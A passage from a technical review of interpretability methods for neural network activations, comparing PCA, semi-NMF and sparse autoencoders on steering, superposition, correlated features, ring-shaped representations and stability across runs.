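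Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat the difference in means, even though semi-NMF uses no labels and the difference in means uses the concept's description to find its direction. The researchers computed the difference in means for each concept from 72 sentences about it and 72 neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues suggest that this method also picks up unrelated content because it averages over all the tokens in a sentence, particularly in early layers, where each token's activation reflects little of its context.

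The steering scores were low. Semi-NMF's average in Llama was 0.10 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23, out of a maximum of 2. The standard deviation in layer 23 was 0.32, so some components steered much better than others. A typical component did not produce text that was both fluent and clearly about its concept.

Keeping the best of 14 results raises every method's score. Trying both signs also skips a test that semi-NMF should pass, which is whether adding a component promotes its concept. Semi-NMF's coefficients are non-negative, so each component appears in the data in only one direction. If the concept appears when someone subtracts the component, the label describes what the component suppresses. Shafran and colleagues allow for this, but a count of how often subtraction gave the best result would provide the missing test.

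For later layers, GPT-4o-mini described each direction using the tokens that the direction most promotes or suppresses under the logit lens. A random group of 143 neurons also promotes some tokens, so it would get a matching description too. Steering with random groups would show how much of the score comes from labelling a direction by its own effects.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences, the labels and the test sentences, and also judged the results. Its judgements had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human judgements on 50 examples, which supports using it as a judge but doesn't test the quality of the sentences and labels it wrote.

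They did not run PCA or independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components, because earlier studies had found that both were worse than SAEs for steering. But semi-NMF beat the SAEs here, on an unusually small dataset, so rankings from other conditions can't establish how PCA would have compared. The benchmarks used at most 400 components, so it is unclear whether semi-NMF would still work with the thousands that a broad collection of text might need.

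### Neurons for days of the week

Shafran and colleagues then factorised the components themselves. If X ≈ C₀D₀ and D₀ ≈ C₁D₁, with C₀ and C₁ non-negative, then

X ≈ (C₀C₁)D₁

so each fine component in D₀ is approximately a non-negative mixture of the coarser ones in D₁. On 200 sentences about dates and times, with 400, 200, 100 and finally 50 components, components for single days of GPT-2 Small merged into ones for the middle or end of the week, and then into one for days in general.

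Repeated factorisation always produces some hierarchy, so they tested whether coarse components have the same effects as the fine ones beneath them. They amplified each component separately and recorded which tokens gained most. In Llama, 46% of the tokens promoted by the fine components were also promoted by their coarse component, compared with 5% for randomly matched components. In Gemma the figures were 37% and 0%. Random matching is a weak baseline, because the factorisation builds fine components out of coarse ones, so they share neurons by construction. A better control would add up a random set of fine components and check whether the sum promotes their tokens equally well.

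The experiment on individual days is more convincing. The components for the seven days shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons that the others lacked. Shafran and colleagues amplified these groups separately in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the logit, the score from which the model computes a token's probability, for each day's name:

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Average change for the other six | Difference |
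|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −0.8 | 2.8 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −2.7 | 3.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −3.1 | 5.6 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.4 | 3.7 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −1.2 | 3.8 |

Each group raised its own day and lowered all the others, except that Thursday's neurons raised Wednesday by 0.6 and Saturday's raised Sunday by 0.7. The core group raised all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0.

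Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the result for the core group is hard to interpret without knowing how the logits of other words changed. If "January" and "table" also rose by 5, the core neurons would not be specific to days. The last column of the table avoids this problem because subtracting one day's change from another's removes any common shift. Even the smallest difference, for Saturday, multiplies its odds against a typical other day by about 14. The division into neurons for particular days therefore has good causal support, but the claim about a shared core still needs a comparison with words that are not days.

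### How little the sign constraint does

Shafran and colleagues chose semi-NMF because Lee and Seung had shown that non-negativity encourages representations built by adding parts together. But Lee and Seung's method requires both matrices to be non-negative. Gillis and Kumar prove that constraining only the coefficients, as semi-NMF does, has very little effect on the fit.

Start with any factorisation with k − 1 components, b₁ to bₖ₋₁, and coefficients of any sign. Add one more component:

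bₖ = −(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ₋₁)

The k components now add up to zero, so increasing all the coefficients of a sample by the same amount leaves its reconstruction unchanged. For example, suppose a sample is 2b₁ − 3b₂, and the new component is b₃ = −b₁ − b₂. The coefficients 2, −3 and 0 become 5, 0 and 3 after adding 3 to each, and

5b₁ + 0b₂ + 3b₃ = 2b₁ − 3b₂

The same step works for every sample, so one additional component removes all the negative coefficients. If the original factorisation is the truncated SVD of X, without centring, it follows that

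σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + … ≤ lowest semi-NMF error ≤ σ²ₖ + σ²ₖ₊₁ + …

The lowest error that semi-NMF can achieve with k components lies between the lowest error of any factorisation with k components and the lowest with k − 1. With 100 components, the sign constraint therefore raises the error by at most as much as removing the hundredth component from the best unconstrained factorisation.

Semi-NMF often reconstructs the data as accurately as the SVD, despite its non-negativity constraint. Gillis and Kumar show that it matches the SVD exactly if some direction has a positive dot product with every nonzero row of the SVD's reconstruction. If those rows have no negative entries, (1,1,…,1) is such a direction. On Lee and Seung's face photographs, semi-NMF with 49 components had the same error as the SVD. It also matched the SVD on the waveform data, which have mixed signs, and came within 0.3% of it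 on the ionosphere data. Gillis and Kumar therefore doubt that semi-NMF makes sense for non-negative data without a further constraint, and they suggest sparsity.

The constraint also leaves most of the rotation ambiguity in place. If C is non-negative and R is any invertible matrix with no negative entries, then CR is also non-negative. Semi-NMF allows R⁻¹D to have any signs, so CR and R⁻¹D are another valid solution with the same error. Semi-NMF with two or more components is therefore never identifiable from its objective alone. NMF would rule out many of these alternatives because R⁻¹D would have negative entries.

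In the two-neuron example from earlier, where the samples lie along (2,1) and (1,2), semi-NMF can return f1 and f2. It can also return (1,−1) and (−1,2), since

(2,1) = 5(1,−1) + 3(−1,2)

(1,2) = 4(1,−1) + 3(−1,2)

Neither component resembles any sample. Both coefficients are large and positive, and the components mostly cancel each other, which NMF prevents. The cone can widen beyond the region where activations are non-negative until every sample is well inside the cone, where no coefficient is zero. This may be why Ding and colleagues found that between 82% and 99.9% of semi-NMF's coefficients were nonzero on their seven datasets.

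### Separating sparsity, signs and starting points

These results concern semi-NMF without sparse components. The version that Shafran and colleagues used keeps only 1% of each component's entries, or 143 neurons, so its error could be far above the SVD's. Sparsity also removes much of the ambiguity, because mixing two components with different groups of 143 neurons usually gives one with more than 143 nonzero entries. Sparsity is a much stronger constraint than the sign constraint, and more likely to be why the components are clear.

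Their own checks support this only in part. The table gives the average combined steering score in Llama for three levels of sparsity:

| Entries kept | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Keeping 1% of each component gave the best average in every layer, though the differences were small compared with the variation between components. The detection scores showed no consistent trend. The comparison is missing the most informative case, which is no sparsity, since even at 10%, nine-tenths of each component is zero.

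The starting point could also affect the result, because the objective allows many solutions. Shafran and colleagues compared random, k-means and SVD-based starts and found similar steering scores for all three. K-means starts converged fastest, in about 1,500 iterations on average, compared with 3,300 for random starts. The similar scores are evidence that the components' interpretability does not come from a good start. The three starts may still have led to different components, since different sets can have the same average score.

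An experiment to separate these causes would run four methods on the same activations, with the same number of components:

| | Non-negative coefficients | Coefficients of any sign |
|---|---|---|
| All entries kept | Plain semi-NMF | SVD |
| 1% of entries kept | The version by Shafran and colleagues | Sparse factorisation without the sign constraint |

Researchers would need to run each method except SVD several times from each type of initialization, with random groups of neurons of the same size as a baseline. In every layer, they should label each direction from the inputs that activate it most strongly, so that no direction is judged against a description of its own effects. They should also fix the sign of each direction before steering. Where the coefficients can have either sign, they could label and test the positive and negative ends of a component separately.

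If the two methods in the bottom row score about the same and both beat those in the top row, sparsity explains the difference. If the methods in the left column score higher whether or not the components are sparse, the sign constraint matters more than the mathematics of the fit would suggest. To measure the effect of the starting point, the researchers should compare scores across runs and also match the components by cosine similarity. If equally interpretable runs return different components, researchers can't treat any one set as the layer's own units.

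## When orthogonal components misdescribe the network

PCA avoids most of semi-NMF's ambiguity by requiring its components to be orthogonal, but this doesn't make them match the network's features. In the two-neuron example, PCA returned f1 + f2 and f1 − f2. Overlapping directions are only one cause of this mismatch, and different causes need different remedies.

### More features than dimensions

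Suppose a residual stream has only two dimensions but represents three features, at 120 degrees to one another:

f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−0.5, 0.87), f3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each sample contains one feature, at strength 1 or 2, which gives six samples. Their average is zero, and ZᵀZ has rows (7.5, 0) and (0, 7.5). The two eigenvalues are equal, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary. A slight change in how often f1 occurs is enough to fix them. The table shows the resulting PC1 coefficients at strength 1, ignoring the small shift from centring:

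| Feature in the sample | PC1 if f1 is slightly more common | PC1 if f1 is slightly less common |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | 0 |
| f2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| f3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

In the first case, a person would probably label PC1 "f1 versus everything else". In the second, the label would be "f2 versus f3", and f1 would seem to be missing. Keeping more components can't help, because a plane contains at most two mutually orthogonal directions.

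The network can still use all three features. To read f1, a later layer can take the dot product of the activation with f1 and apply ReLU. For the sample 2f1, the dot products with the three features are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0. The same procedure recovers the correct feature strengths for all six samples. A linear readout of f1 can't do this, even with a constant added. To output zero for f2 and f3 at both strengths, its weights would have to be orthogonal to both features, and since f2 and f3 span the plane, it would output zero for f1 as well.

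The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. If f1 and f2 are both present at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so f1 and f2 each register at half their actual strength.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. It studied small networks trained to compress a list of feature amounts into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. Each amount is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1, and the loss weights errors on some features more heavily than errors on others. One version of the network is linear, and the other applies ReLU to its output.

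With 20 features and five dimensions, the linear network always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. Elhage and colleagues compare this to learning the top principal components. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always present. As features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first by putting pairs of them in opposite directions along one line.

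The difference comes from a tradeoff between error and interference. Storing another feature reduces the error on that feature but makes each feature look like a small amount of the others. In a linear network, this interference always outweighs the benefit once the dimensions are full, but ReLU makes negative interference harmless when only one feature is active. For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, as in the example.

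In another experiment, with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the network stored about two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity, again in opposite pairs. PCA on those activations would again be no more likely to return the lines the pairs lie along than any others. It could return at most 30 components, enough for one per pair with a feature at either end, but the features all have the same frequency and strength, so all 30 lines have the same variance.

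Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The experiments show that superposition can occur, but not how common it is in a language model.

A scatter plot of the coefficients of two components can reveal the problem. In the example, the samples form three spokes, too many for two axes to describe. Another sign is that unrelated groups of inputs fall at the same end of a component, as f2 and f3 do in the first case. Components that differ between random halves of the data are a weaker sign, because the difference can result from near-equal eigenvalues, which have other causes too.

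The best remedy is a method that allows more components than dimensions and favours sparse coefficients, such as an SAE. In the example, fitting three components of length 1 with non-negative coefficients and a small sparsity penalty would recover the directions of f1, f2 and f3, but adding components to PCA would not.

### Features that occur together

PCA can also mix features that are at right angles, if they tend to occur in the same samples. Suppose f1 = (1,0) represents legal language and f2 = (0,1) represents a formal tone. Let their amounts have variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c. The covariance matrix has rows (v₁, c) and (c, v₂), and PC1 tilts away from f1 towards f2 by an angle θ, where

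tan 2θ = 2c / (v₁ − v₂)

| Variance of f1 | Variance of f2 | Correlation | Tilt of PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0° |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 11° |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 35° |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 45° |

If two features have equal variance, even a very weak correlation between them makes PCA return their sum and difference. For example, if a network stores "legal" and "formal" as separate features, a person would see one component for "formal legal text" and another for "legal versus formal".

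One sign that two components are the sum and difference of two features is that many samples have coefficients of about the same size on both. A text that is legal but not formal lies equally far along the sum and the difference, so it falls on a diagonal of a scatter plot of the coefficients instead of on an axis. Centring moves the point where the diagonals cross. If the features are sparse, rotating the two components within their plane until most coefficients are close to zero can recover the features. Adding informal legal texts and formal texts on other subjects to the dataset also helps, because it reduces the correlation between the features. If two features always occur in the same proportion, no method that uses only X can separate them.

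In some cases, the sum of two correlated features correctly describes what the network stores. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-dimensional network six features in three pairs, with the features in each pair always present or absent together. When the features were very sparse, the network stored all six directions in a hexagon, with paired features next to each other. As the features became less sparse, each pair merged into one direction. If a network has room for only one of two correlated features a and b, it stores (a + b)/√2 and discards (a − b)/√2. The network then no longer distinguishes a from b, though a person may think of them as separate concepts.

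Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that realistic correlations can make a network's own arrangement of features resemble PCA. They trained similar autoencoders on Wikipedia text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common ones like prepositions, and each sample recorded which of these words appeared in a 20-line passage.

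In these networks, interference between related words can be useful. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas" in the many passages that contain both. When "December" appears without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative constant can suppress the false signal. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames moderately well in real passages but almost not at all when each word was the only input. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it.

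Whether a network uses this PCA-like arrangement depends on how much it has to compress. Prieto and colleagues created 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, like those of months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged them in the same ring as a linear network, which learns the top principal components. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

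Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours the PCA-like arrangement. Storing d features separately and filtering out the interference requires weights whose squares sum to about d, while projecting onto m principal components requires a sum of only m, which is smaller than d. This may be relevant to language models, which are usually trained with weight decay, but the main experiments used autoencoders on lists of words. In a small transformer trained to recall which words had appeared so far, words also formed clusters and the months formed a ring.

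Even in a PCA-like network, the features are not the principal components. If the words for the twelve months form a ring, their directions all lie in one plane. PCA finds that plane correctly, but neither of the two axes it returns corresponds to a month.

### Variance and use

The two-class example showed that a direction with little variance can carry all the information about a property. The reverse is also true, since a direction with a great deal of variance may have no effect on what the network does next. Suppose a later layer reads the direction g from the activations. The variance of what it reads is

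λ₁(v₁·g)² + λ₂(v₂·g)² + …

where λᵢ is now the variance along component vᵢ. Suppose the first component has a variance of 100 and a dot product of 0.01 with g, and the second has a variance of 1 and a dot product of 1. Their contributions are 0.01 and 1. The second component holds about 1% of the variance in the activations and 99% of the variance in what the layer reads. PCA takes only the variances into account.

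How strongly a network represents a feature may also have little to do with that feature's importance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes experiments that controlled several properties of the features a model learned. These properties had little effect on the features' roles in the model's input-output behaviour, but they substantially changed how strongly the model represented each feature. The model represented easily computed features more strongly than complex ones, and features learned early more strongly than those learned late. Representation strength also depended on how often a feature appeared in training and where in the output the model had to report it.

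These results suggest that a feature's strength s in the variance formula p(1 − p)s² depends partly on the model's training history. The order of the principal components can therefore reflect which features the model learned first, even if all the features matter equally to its output.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested the effect of discarding low-variance directions. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models have to predict the type of the next closing bracket, which their second layer does by attending to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

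The researchers collected the queries and keys of the second layer, the short vectors whose dot products determine attention, from 1,000 training sequences. They applied SVD to these vectors and ran the model with its queries and keys projected onto the top few singular vectors. With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on new sequences whose patterns of opening and closing had appeared in training. On patterns absent from training, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

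The leading directions seem to capture only coarse information about nesting depth. One of them separates odd depths from even ones. This may be enough for familiar patterns, but the model needs finer distinctions for unfamiliar ones. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, an eight-dimensional version of the model failed at some depths, such as 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

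They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the original model better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, but deeper nesting in Java did not worsen the match. The largest effect came from one head that helps copy names from earlier in the code. When this head was reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the model's predictions for repeated names agreed with the original's 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on unseen languages.

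Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The 1,000 sequences may have lacked the variation that the model needs for new patterns, in which case fitting the SVD to more varied inputs would help. Or the inputs may have contained the relevant features, but with too little variance to reach the top components, and more varied inputs might not fix that. Refitting the SVD with the new patterns included, at the same number of dimensions, would help distinguish these explanations. The models were small and the tasks narrow, so the size of the gap in a large language model is unknown.

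A rule such as "keep 90% of the variance" therefore may not match what the network needs. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, call such a threshold an explicit cutoff because an analyst imposes it. They contrast it with the implicit cutoff, which is the finest level of detail the trained network has learned to resolve, and argue that a good method should align the two. They count low-variance directions as some evidence that a network treats fine details as negligible, but the bracket models show that this inference can be wrong.

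The clearest sign that orthogonal components misdescribe the network is that the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions on inputs like those used for fitting but not on others. Another sign is that removing a component changes the output far more than its share of the variance would suggest. The remedy is to rank components by their effect on the output, measured on more than one kind of input.

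### Waves without an oscillation

Sometimes the rows of X have a natural order. For example, a researcher might average a layer's activations at each position across many texts, or record the same activations at successive stages of training. If neighbouring rows are similar, PCA tends to return coefficients that rise and fall like waves, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

The simplest case is a random walk, in which each row equals the previous row plus independent random noise in every neuron. Let Δ be the matrix that subtracts each row from the next, so that ΔZ is pure noise. PCA's coefficients are proportional to the eigenvectors of ZZᵀ. With many neurons, ZZᵀ is close to a multiple of the pseudo-inverse of ΔᵀΔ, which has the same eigenvectors as ΔᵀΔ itself. For n rows, these are the cosine waves

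cos(πj(t − ½)/n)

where t is the row number and j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first component completes half a cycle over the whole recording, the second a full cycle, and the third one and a half. In a long walk, component j holds a share of 6/(π²j²) of the variance:

| Component | Shape of its coefficients | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half a cycle, from one extreme to the other | 61% |
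| 2 | One cycle, with the ends opposite the middle | 15% |
| 3 | One and a half cycles | 7% |

Three components explain 83% of the variance in data that have no structure except continuity. All three are also easy to label. PC1 looks like "early versus late", PC2 looks like "middle versus ends", and plotting one against the other gives a smooth arch.

The same problem occurs in neuroscience, where PCA can produce waves from recordings that don't contain any. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work on these phantom oscillations, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that dimensionality reduction optimises particular statistical properties of the data, which don't always agree with the most intuitive explanation.

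Changing the length of the recording is a good way to detect a wave that PCA has produced from a random walk. A real rhythm that repeats every 50 tokens will still do so when the researcher analyses only the first half of each text. The first component of a random walk completes half a cycle at either length, so halving the text halves its period. Shuffling the rows doesn't help, because it only reorders the coefficients.

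The best safeguard is to run PCA on random data with the same smoothness and the same number of rows and columns. If the same waves appear, the components describe the smoothness of the recording. They still summarise the data accurately, but they are not evidence of an oscillating feature.

### Circles in language models

Related patterns appear in language models when the samples are words with a natural order. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) ran PCA on activations from layer 8 of Mistral-7B. Days of the week and months formed rings, and ages formed a curve.

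Word statistics alone can produce a ring. Prieto and colleagues found that January appears near February and December more often than near August. Suppose, as a simplification, that the covariance of two months depends only on the number of months u between them, and call it r(u). Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave around the year gives

Σᵤ r(u) cos(ω(t − u)) = [Σᵤ r(u) cos(ωu)] cos(ωt)

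where ω is the frequency of a wave that fits a whole number of cycles into the year. (The sine terms cancel because r(u) = r(−u).) The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same is true of the matching sine wave, with the same eigenvalue. If the slowest pair has the largest eigenvalue, plotting the first two components against each other gives a circle.

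Prieto and colleagues confirmed this by running PCA on the word data for the twelve months, without a network, and getting a ring. Their autoencoder's directions for the months also formed a ring. That ring rose and fell along the third component, as one would expect if that component were a faster wave.

Other rings come from the network's computation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so the numbers had no correlations that could produce a ring. The network represented each number by sines and cosines because they are useful for the addition. When the researchers kept only the directions that encode these sines and cosines and replaced the rest with their averages, accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. When they instead removed only those directions, accuracy fell to 3%.

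A PCA plot can't distinguish the two origins. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the items occur together in the data in a pattern that matches the ring. But a network may learn to use a ring that came from word statistics, so knowing the origin isn't enough to tell whether the network uses the ring. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this by moving Mistral's activations around the rings for days and months. This changed the probabilities of the day and month names it predicted, which is evidence that Mistral uses the rings, whatever their origin.

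PC2 of a curve often separates the middle from both ends, as in the random walk. Someone who looked only at PC2 of the curve for ages might conclude that the model has a feature for middle age, when it may only represent age along that curve.

### A correct subspace with arbitrary axes

In many of these examples, PCA finds the right subspace but the wrong axes within it. The three features at 120 degrees, the co-occurring features and the months all lie exactly in the plane of the two components.

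A person can study a subspace without choosing axes. If the columns of V are the components that span it, the part of an activation row x inside the subspace is xVVᵀ. Replacing V with VQ, where Q is any rotation, gives

x(VQ)(VQ)ᵀ = xVQQᵀVᵀ = xVVᵀ

Removing a whole subspace from an activation, or replacing it with the same part of another sample's activation, has the same effect whichever axes PCA returned for it. For a ring of months, the meaningful quantity is the angle around the ring, which we can measure with any pair of axes in the plane. But these tests need the right subspace, and variance does not always show which directions belong to the same subspace.

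Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that features often come in groups whose members exclude one another. If the previous word is "the", for example, it can't be any other word. Members of such a group can share a small subspace with little harm because they are never active at the same time. Features from different groups do occur together, so the network benefits from keeping their subspaces orthogonal.

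They tested this in a toy network like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 40 features in two groups of 20 and only 12 dimensions. At most one feature from each group was active at a time. After training, every feature in one group was orthogonal to every feature in the other, but the features within each group were in superposition in about five dimensions, so the assumption of orthogonality held only between groups.

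Huang and Hahn look for such subspaces using activations alone. They rotate the space, divide the new coordinates into blocks, and adjust the rotation so that each sample is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each block. Suppose three features lie in a horizontal plane, as in the 120-degree example, two more point up and down, and each sample contains one feature from each group. The samples fall on three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, so neighbours tend to be closer there than in a vertical plane, where the samples spread over an area. The method also merges blocks that share too much information.

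They compared this method with PCA on GPT-2 Small, using five tests based on parts of the model whose function earlier researchers had worked out. Each test changes one piece of information in the prompt, such as the previous token, and replaces the activations in one subspace at a time with those from the changed prompt. If the subspaces match the model's variables, most of the effect should come from one of them. The score is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when the effect is spread evenly and approaches 1 when it is concentrated in one subspace. The averages are over the five tests and three ways of adjusting for the size of each subspace:

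| Subspaces | Average score |
|---|---|
| Huang and Hahn's method | 0.71 |
| PCA, largest blocks at one end of the spectrum | 0.38 |
| PCA, largest blocks at the other end | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn's method scored higher than both PCA versions in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Neither orthogonality nor block size explains the gap, because all the subspaces are orthogonal and the PCA versions used the same block sizes. PCA probably scored lower because it groups directions by variance, which can split one variable across several subspaces. The tests cover only a few known variables in a small model, so they don't show that the whole activation space divides neatly into subspaces that each represent one variable.

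### Local and global PCA

PCA may also work better on a narrow set of inputs. In a larger toy network with two sets of correlated features, Elhage and colleagues found that features within each set were nearly at right angles, even though the network as a whole used superposition. If real networks do the same, PCA could be reasonable on inputs that activate only one set. (Huang and Hahn's groups have superposition inside them because their members never occur together. Members of a correlated set do occur together, so the network benefits from separating them.)

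Dalili and Mahdavi found that activations can be much simpler on narrow inputs. In layer 7 of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, 14 components explained 90% of the variance for prompts about dates and times, and 33 did for prompts about geography. Low dimensionality doesn't show that the individual components are features, but it leaves fewer of them to examine.

They also compared local and global PCA on ordinary web text. They divided 120,000 activations from the same layer into 256 clusters with k-means and ran PCA with 16 components in each cluster. To reconstruct a new activation, they projected it onto the combined span of up to 16 of these local subspaces. Global PCA used one set of 256 components for every activation.

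| | Local PCA | Global PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Directions stored | 4,096 | 256 |
| Most directions used for one activation | 256 | 256 |
| Variance explained in 30,000 new activations | 84.0% | 74.5% |

Local PCA reduced the unexplained variance by more than a third, from 25.5% to 16.0%. This suggests that different inputs occupy different subspaces, which one global set of components describes poorly. But the local model stores 16 times as many directions and can use a different subset for each activation, so some improvement is expected. A comparison with another method that stores 4,096 directions, such as an SAE, would show how much of the gain depends on grouping directions into local subspaces. Global PCA explained 74.5% of the variance, which also suggests that the researchers normalised the activations or left out the tokens with massive activations, since PC1 alone would otherwise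 probably explain more than that.

Their subspace-aware SAE builds on the same idea by activating small groups of directions instead of single ones, which can help with rings. If only one direction can be active at a time, with a non-negative coefficient, it takes 32 directions to reconstruct every point on a circle to within 10% of its radius. A group of two directions can reconstruct every point exactly. An ordinary SAE may therefore split a ring into many short arcs, whereas PCA on the months alone would return the whole plane.

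In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi removed the subspace of one group associated with months. On prompts that called for a month name, the model's average probability of producing one fell from 86% to 41%, while removing a random subspace left it at 86%. This supports treating the group as a unit.

On GPT-2, the groups also identified which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, more accurately than single SAE directions did (86% against 69% for the best ordinary SAE). However, short descriptions were slightly less accurate at predicting when a group would be active (83%) than when a single direction would be (86–88%). A group that covers all the months may be harder to summarise than a direction that covers one. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide meaningful coordinates inside it, and that they often had to look for these by hand.

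## Testing the components and choosing a method

A component with a clear label may still be an artifact of the chosen inputs, the random starting point, or the reader's readiness to see a pattern. Tests can rule out these explanations one at a time. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because many components will fail them and won't need to be tested by intervening on the model.

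An analyst should first divide the documents into separate sets for fitting, labelling and testing. Dividing by token isn't enough, because tokens from the same document share a topic and style, so the test data wouldn't really be new. Delisle and Tan, for example, used different Wikipedia articles for ranking SAE directions, describing them and testing the descriptions.

### Shuffled data and untrained networks

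Every decomposition returns components, even for pure noise. Suppose d neurons vary independently, each with a variance of 1. With n samples, nearly all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix lie between

(1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))²

For 4,096 neurons and 10,000 samples, this range is 0.13 to 2.69, so PC1 has almost 2.7 times the average variance even though the true variance is the same in every direction. With 100,000 samples, PC1 still has about 1.45 times the average.

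Shuffling each column of X separately gives the same kind of comparison but keeps each neuron's own distribution, including its zeros and outliers. If the neurons were unrelated, there would be only a 1 in 100 chance of PC1 explaining more variance in the real data than in all of 99 shuffled copies. But this test is easy to pass, because neurons in almost any layer vary together. Even a PC1 that mostly reflects massive activations will pass easily if several neurons have their outliers on the same tokens.

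For semi-NMF and SAEs, a stricter comparison uses random Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as X. PCA depends only on the covariance, so it returns almost the same components for the copy as for the real data. A method that looks for sparse structure should do better on the real data. If it reconstructs the Gaussian copy equally well with equally few active components, it has probably found nothing that the covariance did not already contain. (The copy has negative entries, so this comparison does not suit NMF.)

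Neither comparison shows whether the structure comes from training. To test this, the analyst can run the same inputs through a copy of the network with random weights. Similar inputs produce similar activations even in an untrained network, which is why CRAFT still found groups of crops with similar colours in an untrained image network. The neurons of the two networks do not correspond, so the analyst should correlate the columns of C over the same samples instead of comparing the components' directions. A close match suggests that the component reflects the inputs. A component without a match probably depends on training, but the test doesn't show what the network uses it for.

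### Agreement between data halves and restarts

Fitting the method to two random halves of the documents and comparing the components tests whether they depend on the sample. NMF and SAEs also need to be fitted twice to the same data from different random starts, to test whether the components depend on the optimisation. This second test is uninformative for PCA, which has no random start.

Comparing two runs involves computing the cosine similarity between every component of one and every component of the other, then pairing the components one to one to maximize the average similarity. For PCA, the pairing uses the absolute value of each similarity.

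Measuring the similarity between directions from different runs requires a baseline, because some similarity arises by chance. For a random direction in d dimensions, the best match among m other random directions has a cosine of very roughly √(2 ln m / d). This is about 0.14 for Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, which have 768 dimensions and 3,072 directions. Between two of their runs, the best matches for the 50 most important directions had an average cosine of only 0.18.

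The baseline is much higher for NMF. Two vectors without negative entries can't have a negative cosine, and if their entries are the absolute values of normally distributed random numbers, their cosine is about 2/π, or 0.64. A cosine of 0.7, Delisle and Tan's threshold for a shared direction, would therefore be weak evidence of one for dense NMF components. Shuffling the entries within each component and matching again gives a suitable baseline.

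When individual components disagree, the space they span may still be stable. Let the rows of A and B be orthonormal bases of two subspaces, with p and q dimensions. The singular values of ABᵀ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. If one subspace contains the other, all of these cosines are 1. For random subspaces, the average squared cosine is

max(p, q) / d

Delisle and Tan used this measure to compare groups of SAE directions that partly align with PC1. In GPT-2, the groups had an average squared cosine of 0.68, compared with 0.59 expected by chance for 455 directions in 768 dimensions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the average was lower, at 0.36, but it is much stronger evidence of a shared subspace because the chance level for 141 directions in 3,584 dimensions was only 0.04.

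In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) measured agreement across restarts for several methods. They decomposed the final layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer, three times on the same data and matched the components one to one. Their own method, DUNE, splits each neuron into subunits that add up exactly to the original neuron. An archetypal SAE is an SAE variant designed for stability, and a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of active directions per sample.

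| Method | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|
| PCA | 1.00 |
| DUNE | 0.92 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.87 |
| TopK SAE | 0.81 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.77 |
| Original SAE design | 0.13 |

PCA got a perfect score because it has no random start. When Fel, Boutin and colleagues instead varied the images used for fitting, PCA was the least stable of the three methods they tested, and much less stable than NMF. Both results can be correct because the tests measure different kinds of stability.

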